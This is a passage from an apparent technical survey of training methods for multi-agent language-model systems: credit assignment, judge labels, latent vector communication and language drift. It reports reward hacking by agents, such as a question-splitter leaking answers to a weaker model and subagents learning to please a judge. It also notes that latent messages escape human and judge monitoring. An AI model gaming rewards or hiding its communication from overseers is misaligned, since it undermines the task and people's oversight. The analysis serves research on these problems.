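A higher score for the system doesn't show that the agents have learned to work together. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) trained two systems by reinforcement learning on the final answer alone and then checked what each agent did.

In the first system, a 7-billion-parameter model splits a question into simpler ones, and a much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model answers them in turn. The first model also receives passages that contain the answer, but its job is only to split the question. As accuracy rose, the share of its questions that contained the answer went from 14% to 60%, and in those cases the second model only had to copy it.

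The second system searches Wikipedia and answers yes-or-no questions from the passage it finds. To test whether the reader still used the passage, Cao and colleagues replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, one altered passage moved Mount Diablo from California to Nevada, which changes whether it is in the same state as Mount Tamalpais. The reader gave the answer that fitted the altered passage 86% of the time before joint training and 54% afterwards, although its accuracy on normal questions had gone up. A reader that ignored the passage would have scored about 51%.

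Cao and colleagues call this role drift, and their remedy is a penalty. For each possible next token $v$ after the text $h$, they compute how much the agent's role instructions change its log-probability:

$$u(h,v)=\log p(v\mid h,\text{role prompt})-\log p(v\mid h,\text{neutral prompt})$$

The penalty grows with the squared difference between these values and the same values before training, after subtracting the average over the most likely tokens. The agent can still improve at the task in general, but its instructions must keep roughly their original effect. The penalty removed 86% of the first system's gain in accuracy. This figure depends on the penalty's strength, and the penalty may also block some legitimate learning, so it is not an exact measure of how much of the gain came from the shortcut.

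They used reinforcement learning, but they list SysDPO among the methods that do not reward an agent for keeping to its role. The joint preference loss allows the same shortcuts because its labels come only from final outputs. In the two-model system of Wang and colleagues, B receives the question as well as A's answer, so it could improve by answering the question itself and ignoring A. The experiment with altered passages suggests testing for this by giving B an answer that A wrote to a different question and seeing whether the final output changes.

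## Sharing out credit when all agents have one result

The joint preference loss scores every agent by the final output, as does most reinforcement learning on teams of language models. Neither method measures how much each agent contributed. Most research on this problem, called credit assignment, has used reinforcement learning, and researchers proposed several remedies in 2025 and 2026.

### One number for every agent

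Many of these methods build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The system runs $N$ times on the same request, and a reward function scores each run. GRPO then compares each reward $R_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This number is the run's advantage. If two of eight runs are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the correct runs have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the texts in runs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The group mean is the baseline, so developers don't need a second network to predict the reward.

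In a team, the simplest choice is to give every agent the advantage of the whole run. Let $p_k^{(i)}$ be the probability that agent $k$ gives the text it wrote in run $i$. If the agent writes one text per run, GRPO moves its parameters in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log p_k^{(i)}$$

which is a score-function estimate with a shared reward. SysDPO-Direct moves the same parameters in the direction

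$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big(\nabla\log p_k^{w}-\nabla\log p_k^{l}\big)$$

(Here $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the sigmoid, not the standard deviation.) For a group of two runs, one correct and one wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1, so GRPO's step is half the difference between the two gradients. The weight in SysDPO-Direct is also one half at the start of training, so with $\beta=1$ the two methods give every agent the same first update.

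They differ after that because they use different data:

| | Joint preference loss | GRPO with a shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Stored pairs, used many times | New runs from the current agents |
| Judgement | Which of two outputs is better | A score for each output |
| Number shared by all agents | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ | $(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$ |
| No training signal when | The agents already strongly favour the winner | All runs in the group have the same score |

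MARLHF gets its scores from a reward model trained on preference pairs, while most of the studies below check the final answer against a known correct one. With either method, if Agent A writes a good plan and Agent B then makes an arithmetic mistake, training makes the good plan less likely.

### Agents that act in only some runs

GRPO's group mean suits a single model, which acts in every run. In a team, a coordinating agent may call a search agent for only some of them. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, showed that this can make joint training unstable. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the steps at which agent $k$ acts. Apart from a correction that they expect to be small, normalising with the group's figures multiplies the agent's average squared gradient by

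$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose seven of eight runs succeed, and the search agent acts once in each of two runs, one successful and one not. The group mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the search agent's two texts have advantages of 0.38 and −2.65. The factor above is 3.6, but it would be 1 if the mean and standard deviation came only from the search agent's two runs. The group also includes six runs in which the search agent did nothing, and these were probably easier. They raise the mean and shrink the standard deviation, and each change accounts for about half of the factor's excess over 1.

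Dr. MAS normalises each agent's rewards with that agent's own mean and standard deviation. In the example, the two advantages become 1 and −1. If an agent writes exactly one text in every run, its mean and standard deviation are the same as the group's, and Dr. MAS is identical to GRPO. Dr. MAS would therefore make no difference for a fixed chain of two models like the pair in the SysDPO experiments.

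Feng and colleagues tested teams of two agents on mathematics and teams of three on questions that require searching. They report average gains over GRPO of 5.6% and 15.2% in relative terms, which are about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the gain on search comes from one setting, three agents with separate 7-billion-parameter models, where GRPO scored 28.0% and Dr. MAS scored 43.8%. With GRPO, that team had learned never to call its search agent. In the other three search settings, the gain was between 1 and 2.5 points. Per-agent normalisation seems to help mainly by protecting against an occasional collapse.

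### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team avoided joint training by training only one agent, the orchestrator, which divides up a task and creates subagents to work on the parts in parallel. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the team treated their work as "environmental observations rather than differentiable decision points", much like the results of a web search.

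The report gives two reasons for this design, "credit assignment ambiguity and training instability". It explains that "a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless subagent execution", and that a wrong answer does not mean every subagent made a mistake.

Freezing the subagents means that only the orchestrator is trained, and it no longer has to adapt to changing partners. The reward is still just as noisy, because frozen subagents still sample their text at random. In the hint example, freezing Agent B doesn't change the noise in Agent A's gradient estimate.

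The orchestrator also needed extra rewards to learn to use its subagents:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The main term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The first term rewards creating subagents, because otherwise the orchestrator may settle into doing all the work itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

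On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0% on the Kimi Team's accuracy measure, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and answered up to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. This isn't evidence that freezing the subagents works better than training them, because the comparison doesn't include a swarm with trained subagents.

### Measuring one agent's contribution

If all agents learn, one option is to reward each for its own contribution. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyzes when this helps. Much of the analysis concerns systems in which several agents answer the same question and a router chooses one answer to return.

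Giving every agent the shared reward is provably unbiased, meaning that each agent's update follows the true gradient of the system's performance on average. But each update is noisy, because it also reflects the random choices of all the other agents.

Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked is less noisy but biased. Suppose the router picks Agent 1 with probability 0.8 and both agents have the right answer. Without Agent 1, the router would still return a correct answer from Agent 2, yet Agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong show that training then maximises the reward each agent collects when the router picks it, including reward it takes from equally good competitors. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers.

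A better option is to subtract from the reward an estimate of what the system would have received without the agent. This estimate is a baseline, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the agent's own text cannot influence the estimate. The subtraction can therefore help only by reducing noise, and a poor estimate can add noise instead.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried counterfactual credit on a chain of two models. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, they have the Solver answer without the reasoning and subtract the reward for that answer from the team's reward. They can't remove the Solver in the same way, because the system would then have no answer, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's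 reward and the reward it gets when working alone.

The hint example shows how the extra run can add noise. Suppose Agent B gives the preferred answer with probability 0.6 when it gets no hint. We can subtract the average of many such runs, or the result of just one:

| Baseline for Agent A | Average estimate (true value 0.100) | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.37 |
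| One run without a hint | 0.100 | 0.33 |
| Average of many runs without a hint | 0.100 | 0.22 |

Subtracting the score of one run without a hint hardly helps, because B's luck in that run is independent of its luck in the team's run and doesn't cancel. If the Solver's average score alone is the same for all runs on a question, subtracting it has no effect, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean of the team's own runs. The plain difference would then give the Thinker the same signal as the shared reward, plus some noise. Li and colleagues also reshape the difference before they normalise it, which may explain some of their gains.

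Those gains are small. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with all four base models. A single accuracy figure on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Results on other tests were mixed. On a contest set that appears to have 40 problems, counterfactual credit raised accuracy from 20% to 35% with one model and lowered it from 57.5% to 45% with another. It also used more computation than the shared reward. With a different optimiser, it scored 84.4% on the 500 problems with one model, against 87.0% for the shared reward.

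Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments suggest that team size matters. They trained agents with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using a router that picked one answer to grade. Knowing each agent's exact contribution would have reduced the squared size of the updates to between a quarter and a half of its value under the shared reward. But the other candidate answers had no grades, so a program had to estimate them. The standard estimate divides by the probability that the router picks each candidate, which is tiny for some candidates when the router is confident. Late in training, this estimate was 15 times as noisy as the shared reward.

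The modified signal that Ben-Gal and Tong tested had 0.73 times the noise of the shared reward when they did not divide it by the standard deviation. When they did, as in GRPO, it was nearly twice as noisy as the shared reward. Even without the division, the modified signal did not train three agents better than the shared reward did. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the modified signal and by 4.6 points with the shared reward, and all four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered for this test failed.

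With nine agents, rewarding each agent for its estimated contribution did help. Under a shared reward, each agent's reward also varies with the chance results of the other eight, and dividing the credit does no harm when the router picks at random. Agents trained on their estimated contributions beat agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three learning rates in the registered test, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward became clearly worse than before training, while none trained on estimated contributions did. However, the nine agents never read each other's texts, so the result may not carry over to agents that exchange messages.

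### A different signal for each role

Each subagent's contribution to a long investigation is hard to measure, because rerunning the investigation without that subagent would take too much computation. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge each subagent's work. The system being trained does deep research, answering hard questions through long web searches. A main agent hands out subtasks, and subagents send back reports. The same model serves as the main agent and all the subagents.

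The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the subtask, the report and the evidence that the subagent found, but not the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label determines how much of the team's advantage $A$ the subagent receives:

$$g(A)=\begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{helpful}\\ A & \text{neutral}\\ \min(A,0) & \text{harmful}\end{cases}$$

If the team fails and $A=-0.58$, a subagent that wrote a helpful report gets 0, while subagents that wrote neutral or harmful reports get −0.58. If the team succeeds, subagents that wrote harmful reports get 0. The main agent always gets $A$. The program also divides each subagent's share by the number of subagents in the run with a nonzero advantage, so that larger teams don't produce larger updates.

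The labels act as a second reward, although Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the correctness of the final answer as the team's only reward. Suppose half of the runs succeed, so that $A$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and a report has no effect on the outcome. Before the division, the subagent that wrote it receives 0.5 on average if the judge labels it helpful, 0 if neutral and −0.5 if harmful. Subagents will therefore learn to write what the judge considers helpful, whether or not it improves the answer. Unlike a baseline, the label depends on the agent's own text, so the average update no longer follows the gradient of the team's success.

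On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, they compared four versions of the system:

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27% | 13% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27% | 11% | 422 |
| All agents, shared advantage | 71.0% | 21% | 14% | 323 |
| All agents, with labels | 73.5% | 32% | 10% | 244 |

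The last column counts tool calls in sequence, counting only the slowest subagent's calls when several work in parallel. It shows the clearest benefit, a 40% cut from the starting point. The accuracy gains are less certain. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the 2.5-point advantage over the shared signal has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points if we treat the two results as independent. The advantage over no reinforcement learning is only one point. The share of helpful reports is weak evidence because the training used the same labels.

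This also directly compares freezing the subagents with training them. Training only the main agent gave the lowest accuracy of the four, slightly below joint training with a shared advantage, but the difference is well within the noise. This setting may also have another problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues warn that when both roles use one model, training only the main agent can leave the subagents using weights that were never trained for their role.

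Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, used a trained teacher in place of a judge. Their team has a Leader that assigns subtasks, Searchers that look for evidence and summarise it, and an Answerer. First they trained a simpler system, with one Searcher and one Answerer, on whether its answers were correct. They froze the result as the teacher. Then they trained the full team from the original model. The Answerer learns from the correctness of its own answers and the Leader mainly from the team's success. Each token $v$ that a Searcher writes after text $h$ has its own advantage:

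$$A_v=0.01\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid h)}{p_{\text{Searcher}}(v\mid h)}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the Searcher gives it 0.25, the advantage is about 0.007 and the token becomes more likely. This signal exists even when every run on a question fails, whereas GRPO would give none. It trains the Searchers to behave more like a model that has learned to search well on whole questions, but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't estimate how much the token contributed to the answer.

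Across seven sets of questions, the team answered 38.7% correctly. The same kind of team trained with a language model's scores for the Searchers' reports reached 34.6%, so training with the teacher seems to have worked better. The teacher's own simpler system reached 36.1%. The team's 2.6-point lead over that system could come from the team's structure, because the team already scored 3.5 points higher before any training. The team was also allowed up to 12 steps per question, compared with 5 for the simpler system.

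### A local reward that tracks the final result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, learned a separate reward function for each component from the results it leads to. Their method, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, works as follows:

1. Run the system up to the chosen component and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Continue from each output several times and average the final scores.
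3. Label the output with the higher average as the winner, and train the component's reward function on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Improve the component using its own reward function. A language model can train with proximal policy optimisation, while a search procedure can choose a prompt or a setting.
5. Keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set. Then collect a few new pairs, because changing one component alters how useful the others' outputs are.

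Continuing several times makes the labels more accurate. In the hint example, if we continue once from each hint and throw away ties, one label in seven favours the worse hint. With five continuations from each, about one in twenty does.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, including one for recommending products and one for writing code. It beat the best competing method on all five, with relative gains of 2% to 22% and an average of 12%. The learned reward functions agreed with the final result on 78% of pairs. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to score the outputs, agreed on only 50%, no better than chance. This suggests that judging intermediate work by how it looks can be unreliable, although the judge in the deep-research system was a newer model and saw the correct answer.

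They also prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure converges to a point where no change to a single component would help. This point may not be the best one. For example, if two agents both use British spelling and readers would slightly prefer American, neither agent can improve the report by switching alone.

Some methods use written feedback to revise the agents' prompts and leave the weights unchanged, so they also work for models that developers can reach only through an API. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) takes each failed run and gives one agent at a time a hint based on the correct answer, starting with the last agent. The first agent whose corrected output fixes the result gets a new prompt, based on a written comparison of its original and corrected outputs. A hint to a single agent fixed 186 of 244 failures. That agent may not have caused the failure, since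 the hint may simply give the last agent the answer. Average scores on five benchmarks still rose by 11.8 points with GPT-5-mini, compared with 9.2 for the next best method. *MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs no correct answers. It uses a language model to compare the results of an old and a new prompt in the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that read it, and the final output. Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 70.4% for a chain of agents and from 68.3% to 71.1% for a hierarchy.

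### Carrying these ideas into a preference loss

Freezing agents is the easiest of these ideas to use in a factorised preference loss, and the SysDPO experiments already did so. Subtracting the same baseline from both runs' scores has no effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

Adjusting the scale of each agent's updates, as Dr. MAS does, has a natural counterpart. In a chain of two agents, each can have its own penalty strength, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. Define the value of a message as

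$$V(x,y)=\beta_B\log\sum_z \bar p_B(z\mid x,y)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta_B}$$

If B reads both the request and the message, the best agents under the penalised reward satisfy

$$\beta_B\log\frac{p_B^*(z\mid x,y)}{\bar p_B(z\mid x,y)}=r(x,z)-V(x,y),\qquad \beta_A\log\frac{p_A^*(y\mid x)}{\bar p_A(y\mid x)}=V(x,y)-C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ depends only on the request. When we add the two equations, the value of the message cancels. Comparing two runs on the same request removes $C(x)$ as well, and the loss becomes

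$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta_A\Delta_A+\beta_B\Delta_B)\right]$$

A developer could use a smaller $\beta$ for an agent that writes long texts, to stop it from dominating the margin. This changes only the relative size of the agents' updates, so a good message in a losing run still becomes less likely.

To fix that, the data must separate the effect of one agent's choice from chance variation in the others' choices. The equation for A implies that the difference in A's log-ratios between two messages, times $\beta_A$, should equal the difference in the messages' values. A can therefore have its own preference loss, provided the labels reflect each message's value rather than the single answer that followed it. In the hint example with both strengths at 1, the two values differ by $\ln(2.6/1.8)\approx 0.37$, and A should send hint 1 with probability 0.59, as the joint optimum requires.

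Optimas collects almost exactly these labels when it continues several times from each output. It ranks outputs by their average final score, which $V$ approaches when $\beta_B$ is large. At smaller values of $\beta_B$, $V$ gives more weight to B's best answers. A developer could skip the reward function and use DPO to train A directly on the labelled messages, and train B on pairs of answers to a single message. However, with five continuations from each of two messages, each label requires judging ten final outputs. This is practical if a program does the scoring but expensive if people do. The labels also go out of date as B learns.

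Using a judge's labels would take less computation. If the judge labels a message in a losing run as helpful, the program can leave out the part of the gradient that lowers its probability. That might also reduce likelihood displacement. But the result would no longer be the gradient of the joint loss, and the agents would learn to write messages that the judge labels as helpful, as they can in the deep-research system. A teacher's token-by-token signal could be added similarly, but the method of Sun and colleagues applies it to text the agents have just written, so a fixed dataset would not be enough.

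None of these studies puts a measure of individual credit into a factorised preference loss. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* comes close because it labels single steps, but it trains its planner and executor in turn rather than on a joint margin. Credit for single messages is rare in reinforcement learning too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work up to May 2026 and includes 84 hand-picked entries. Two give a training signal to individual messages, and only one estimates what would have happened with a different message.

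## Continuous messages that let the gradient through

A joint preference loss avoids the break in the gradient by treating every message as a recorded constant. The alternative, which researchers call latent communication, is for agents to send each other vectors instead of words. These are the vectors of real numbers that a language model computes before a program draws a token. If the vectors are not converted to tokens on the way, ordinary backpropagation can run from the final loss back into the sender.

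### What an agent can send

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys 18 methods, most of which send one of the following:

- **Input embeddings**, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. Instead of picking one token, the sender can average the embeddings of many, weighted by their probabilities.
- **Hidden states**, the vectors that a layer outputs at each position. These also reflect what the model has computed from the context.
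- **Keys and values.** At each position $j$, every attention layer computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ and stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. A later position $i$ computes a query $q_i$ and receives an average of the stored values:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. If the sender's keys and values join the receiver's cache, the receiver can attend to the sender's work as if it were part of its own context.

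All of this is smooth. For a message $m$ that the sender computes with parameters $\theta_A$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_A}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_A}$$

and no factor is zero because of a jump. In the hint example, let Agent A send the number $\sigma(a)$ instead of drawing a hint, and let B mix its two logits as before. At $a=0$, B receives 0.5 and gives the preferred answer with probability 0.62. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 0.106, and every run gives exactly this number. It is the true slope of a different system, not an estimate of the old slope of 0.1. Gumbel-softmax and the agents of 2016 trained on soft messages and then switched to discrete ones, whereas a latent system keeps sending vectors after training, so that mismatch doesn't arise.

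For backpropagation to give the full gradient, the sender must not sample anything while producing the message. If A writes a plan in words and then sends the hidden states behind those words, the vectors still depend on which tokens it sampled, and backpropagation misses the effect of that sampling. A sender can avoid sampling by taking latent steps, in which it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input.

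Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while one hidden state takes up more than 40,000. These figures measure storage rather than useful information, and Liu accepts that a smaller message can work better than a larger one. Continuous messages also need more memory than text. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the keys and values for 500 positions take about 74 megabytes at two bytes per number, the last layer's hidden states take 4 megabytes, and the text itself takes about 2 kilobytes.

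A pretrained receiver can't use another model's hidden states directly, even if they have the right number of dimensions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *StateBridge* that the final hidden states of Qwen3-4B have norms about 140 times as large on average as those of its input embeddings. Their method rotates and rescales the sender's vectors to match the embeddings, using a formula that needs no training.

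### The shared trace in DiffMAS

Yu and colleagues published DiffMAS in April 2026 to train the message itself. One model plays four roles in turn: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each role before the solver takes $T$ latent steps and appends the resulting keys and values to a shared trace:

$$Z_j=\big[\,Z_{j-1};\;z^{(j)}_1,\dots,z^{(j)}_T\,\big]$$

Nobody overwrites anything, so the trace grows with each agent. The solver reads all of it and writes the answer in words. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a known good answer $y^*$, given the request $x$ and the trace $Z$:

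$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta\big(y^*\mid x,\,Z(\theta)\big)$$

This is teacher forcing, as in ordinary training on existing text, except that the context now contains vectors that depend on $\theta$. It needs worked solutions rather than preferences. Yu and colleagues used just 210 mathematics problems, 50 programming problems and 700 commonsense questions, and trained only small LoRA matrices.

A proposition in the paper supports the choice to append. Suppose instead that each agent replaces the message $h_j$ with a new one $h_{j+1}$, and that this step multiplies the size of any small change by at most $\rho$, where $\rho<1$. With $K$ agents, the chain rule then gives

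$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\right\|\le\rho^{\,K-j}\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_K}\right\|$$

With four agents and $\rho=0.5$, the gradient at the first agent's message is at most an eighth of the gradient at the last one. For the appended trace, the bound is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{(j)}}\right\|\le\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\right\|$$

which contains no factor that shrinks with distance.

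The result is correct but weak. The second inequality holds simply because part of a vector is never longer than the whole, so it would hold even if the solver ignored the planner and the planner's gradient were zero. The first depends entirely on the assumption about $\rho$, which Yu and colleagues do not claim real systems satisfy. They also replaced some agents' latent steps with zeros during training. Accuracy on a mathematics contest fell from 76.7% to 70.0% whichever agents they chose, which they take as a sign that all stages stay accessible. The drop was two problems out of 30 each time.

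### Whether the gradient reaches the earlier agents

The paper is inconsistent about whether training changes the earlier agents. The method section says that gradients pass through every stage, and the appendix says that they flow through the latent messages and change how earlier agents write them. But the caption of the overview diagram says that the earlier agents build the trace "without gradient updates" and that training changes only the final agent's LoRA matrices.

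The accounts would be compatible if all roles share one set of LoRA matrices, because updating the solver would then update every role. The method section does describe a single shared model. But a program could still compute the trace without tracking gradients. No gradient would then pass through the planner's messages, and they would change during training only as a side effect of updates that help the solver read them.

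The method section and the appendix suggest that the models were more likely trained jointly, but none of the reported experiments settles the question. A run that cut the gradient at the trace and kept everything else unchanged would show how much the gradient contributes.

### What DiffMAS gained

The headline result is on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems. Qwen3-8B agents that exchanged text scored 50.0% (15 correct answers), and DiffMAS scored 76.7% (23 correct answers). On AIME 2025, the text agents scored 53.3% and DiffMAS scored 56.7%, a difference of one problem.

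A fairer comparison gives the text agents the same training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same examples as a single agent, then let the four roles communicate in words:

| Test | Questions | Text, untrained | Latent, untrained | Text, trained | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
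| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 43.4% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 1,000 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.8% |

On AIME 2024, the whole advantage disappears, so fine-tuning alone can explain it. On GPQA-Diamond, DiffMAS leads trained text by 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 5 if we treat the results as independent. The 4.6-point lead on OpenBookQA is clearer, but untrained latent messages scored just as well there. The trained text agents also were not trained on one another's messages, so the table doesn't compare latent training with joint training on text.

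Accuracy on AIME 2024 varied with the number of latent steps, from 76.7% with ten steps to 63.3% with 40, 73.3% with 100 and 63.3% with 200. Yu and colleagues conclude that short messages suffice and long ones add noise. But each setting produced only 19 to 23 correct answers, so chance could produce the same pattern. If they chose ten steps based on results from these problems, the headline figure is also a little too high.

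The paper illustrates the weakness of untrained latent messages with an example. Asked about rectangular boxes inside a sphere, the untrained system began to solve a problem about a tetrahedron and ended in gibberish. But the tetrahedron problem is from AIME 2024, so the evaluation may have mixed up two inputs.

### Methods that train one agent at a time, or none

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents Interlat. A sender writes a plan for a household task in a simulated home. The receiver gets the sender's last-layer hidden states for the plan instead of its words, and a small trained network adapts them.

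Du and colleagues first keep the sender fixed and train the receiver and the adapter. One term in the loss rewards the receiver for behaving differently when it gets a message meant for another task, because otherwise it learns to ignore messages. They then freeze the receiver and train a sender to produce much shorter messages in latent steps. The gradient reaches the sender through the frozen receiver, but the two agents never learn at the same time.

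7-billion-parameter models using full-length latent messages succeeded on 70.5% of tasks in familiar rooms and 65.4% in new ones. A model fine-tuned on the same plans as text reached 67.1% and 64.9%. Shortening the messages to eight vectors cut the time to produce one from 9.2 seconds to 0.2, but lowered success to 66.4% in familiar rooms and 60.5% in new ones. With no message, success was 62.1% and 62.2%, so the short messages helped only in familiar rooms.

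Du and colleagues describe joint end-to-end training only for a test with three agents of 0.5 billion parameters each, in which two senders wrote in parallel to one receiver. The agents succeeded on 60.8% of tasks in new rooms with latent messages, compared with 56.8% with text. Du and colleagues didn't train the same three agents separately, so we don't know how much joint training contributed.

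*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) trains neither agent. The sender passes on the token probabilities from its latent steps, and the receiver uses them as weights to average its own embeddings. For each step, the sender also lists 32 tokens associated with its internal state, with a strength for each, and the receiver turns these into a vector that it adds at a middle layer. With Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 54.5%, compared with 46.0% for text, and accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 94.8%, compared with 93.2%. Because neither agent was trained, a gradient can't explain these gains. They may come from extra computation, since on these tests the text sender could write at most 4,096 tokens, while the latent sender could take up to 32,768 steps.

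Other recent work also trains only part of the system. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains an adapter that translates one model's KV cache for another. *Thought Blocks* (2026) trains a module that writes the message and leaves the language model frozen. *Latent Bridge* (2026) trains the receiver and a connecting network, but cuts the gradient at the sender.

| Method | What the sender passes | What training changes |
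|---|---|---|
| DiffMAS | Keys and values | LoRA matrices, probably shared by all agents |
| Interlat, two agents | Hidden states | The receiver, then the sender |
| Interlat, three agents | Hidden states | All agents together |
| J-Comm | Token probabilities and strengths | Nothing |
| StateBridge | Hidden states | Nothing |
| *See What I See, Know What I Think* | Keys and values | An adapter |
| *Thought Blocks* | Keys and values | The module that writes messages |
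| *Latent Bridge* | Final-layer features | The receiver and the connection |

Liu's survey includes no training of its own. It classifies 13 of the 18 methods it covers as training-free, which means few of them use the joint gradient that latent messages make possible.

### Costs compared with the factorised likelihood

Like continuous relaxation, latent communication requires access to both models' internals and enough memory to hold both agents' intermediate results. For the sender to learn, gradients must pass back through the receiver even when the receiver is frozen, whereas SysDPO-Direct needs only the frozen receiver's recorded text.

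The models must also be compatible. Interlat's adapter let a Llama model read messages from a Qwen model, with 71.4% success in new rooms, but a trained adapter fits only one pair of models. Liu points out that sending a cache is faster only if it saves more time than the transfer and any conversion take. The 74-megabyte cache above would take about 0.6 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and almost no time between two agents on one processor.

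The factorised loss also needs a log-ratio for each message. A latent message is usually a deterministic function $m_A(x)$ of the request. After one update, A sends a vector that the reference model would never send, so the log-ratio is infinite.

However, a loss on final outputs can do without it. If A can send only one message for each request, the sum over all possible messages has a single term:

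$$p(z\mid x)=p_B\big(z\mid x,\,m_A(x)\big)$$

DPO could use this probability directly, and its gradient would reach A through $m_A$. This approach would work on ordinary preference pairs with no recorded messages, whereas SysDPO-Sampling has to approximate a sum with $10^{250}$ terms for such pairs. None of the methods above trains on preferences, so this is untested. As with the exact form of SysDPO-Sampling, the reference model would not limit the message. Adding normally distributed noise with variance $s^2$ to each number in the message would give the message a density again, and its divergence from the reference message $\bar m_A$ would be $\|m_A-\bar m_A\|^2/(2s^2)$.

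The main drawback for people is that they can't read vectors. Nobody can compare two latent plans and say which is better, and a judge model can't label a latent report as helpful or harmful. Liu also cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss tampering with a KV cache. J-Comm's token strengths are partly readable. For one medical question, "apoptosis" appeared at 68 of the 400 message positions, though neither the question nor the answer options contained the word. The word was relevant to the answer, but the receiver also answered correctly when given the token strengths from an unrelated question.

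### Whether text messages stay readable

Text is easier to interpret than continuous messages only as long as its words keep their usual meanings, which joint training can change. Agents that invent a language from scratch have no reason to make it legible. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) found that agents earned nearly perfect rewards with most such languages, but people couldn't interpret them. Pretrained agents start with a human language but can drift away from it.

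*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used two pretrained translation models. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. A score-function method rewarded the first model when the second gave the correct German a high probability. The English drifted dramatically. A penalty from an English language model kept the messages looking like English, but their meaning still moved away from the French. Also tying the words to pictures preserved the meaning best. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* reports preserving both grammar and meaning in the same translation game. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) instead used the reward to choose among samples from a language model.

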